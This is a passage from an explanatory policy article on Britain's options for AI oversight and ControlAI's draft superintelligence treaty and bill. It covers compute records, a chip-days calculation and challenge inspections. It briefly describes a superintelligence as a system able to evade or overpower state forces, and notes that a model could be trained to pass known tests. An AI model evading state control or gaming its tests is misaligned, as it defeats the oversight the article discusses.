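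The magazine also quotes President Xi Jinping saying that AI would "always remain under human control", which is close to Burnham's core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Leaders can easily agree to that principle because no one could check whether they follow it.

### What can a country without a leading AI company do?

Britain is better placed than most countries to influence AI companies, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But an American company owns DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States. The British government and its critics named several ways to influence such companies.

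Testing by AISI can find dangerous abilities before criminals do, but Burnham could only ask companies to cooperate. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Narayan himself called testing "good but clearly insufficient".

A country can set conditions for selling AI to its citizens, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act already does this for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies lose more by staying out of a larger market, so such conditions work better for the EU than for Canada. They do little about models that a company never sells, like those behind the Hugging Face attack.

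The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ControlAI's published draft of the British bill, would let the home secretary order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. This power would supply the safeguard Byrne found missing, but not for activities carried out wholly abroad, which the draft exempts.

The British government planned to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Its latest budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A country can adopt these defences without anyone else's permission. They limit the damage from an attack but do not make a superintelligence less likely.

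Britain can set the agenda through its G20 presidency, but the group works by consensus and cannot compel its members. Ahmed cites reports that the White House had told members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Byrne thought domestic regulation was not enough and that the United States and China would ultimately have to agree on a regime for AI "strategic stability and safety".

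### What the treaty would ban

ControlAI's draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This avoids the problem in the Sanders bill of deciding which human abilities to compare a machine with. But nobody could safely wait to see whether a system meets the definition, so the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

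- **Resources**, chiefly the computing power used for AI.
- **Skills**, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.
- **Accelerants**, chiefly AI that carries out AI research with little human direction.

These restrictions cover work that companies do now as well as future systems. Companies already train models that are each better at hacking than the last, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI does a growing share of their research. Much of this work could be a crime if they did it in Britain. Individuals could face up to life in prison, and companies could face a fine of 10% of their worldwide turnover.

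Supporters would consider that breadth necessary, because the precursors are what inspectors can see. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that preventing superintelligence outright is wiser than expecting the industry to stop gambling. An opponent could answer that the same hacking skills help companies find and fix weaknesses in their software.

### How would inspectors check compliance?

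The draft says a treaty should include verification, inspection and enforcement, but leaves the methods to negotiators. Its rules for Britain show what those methods might look like.

The first is a record of computing power. Large suppliers would have to report their total capacity, their customers and, as far as they knew, what each customer was using it for. They would also have to report suspicious use, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

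An invented example shows how accurate such a record would need to be. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and a forbidden training run needs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If a share *u* of the chips is missing from the record, a secret run on those chips would take:

9,000,000 / (1,000,000 × *u*) days

If 5% are missing, the run takes 180 days. If 1% are missing, it takes 900 days, which gives inspectors much longer to notice. But if better training methods cut the required computing power to a third, 1% is enough to finish in 300 days, so the record has to become more accurate as training becomes more efficient.

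Counting chips also doesn't reveal what the recorded chips are being used for. A company could say it was serving customers while it trained a banned model. The draft therefore allows "challenge inspections", in which officials enter a site, examine its records and test its AI systems. The officials could bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass.

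The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also uses the term "challenge inspection", for inspections that one country can demand of another at short notice. No country has demanded one, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. The inspectors in ControlAI's draft would work for the British home secretary, but under a treaty, foreign inspectors would need access to American and Chinese labs, where they might see trade secrets or military work.

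Under the draft, the treaty would also include ways to pressure other countries to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries outside it. A group of countries could try the same with AI chips, but American companies design most of the best ones, so the group would have little to withhold unless the United States joined.

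Insiders may be the best protection against a secret training run, because a large run now involves many engineers and any of them could report it. The draft would give them an anonymous channel to the authorities and immunity for reports made in good faith, and it would make retaliation a crime. Insiders will provide less protection as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will need to know about a run.
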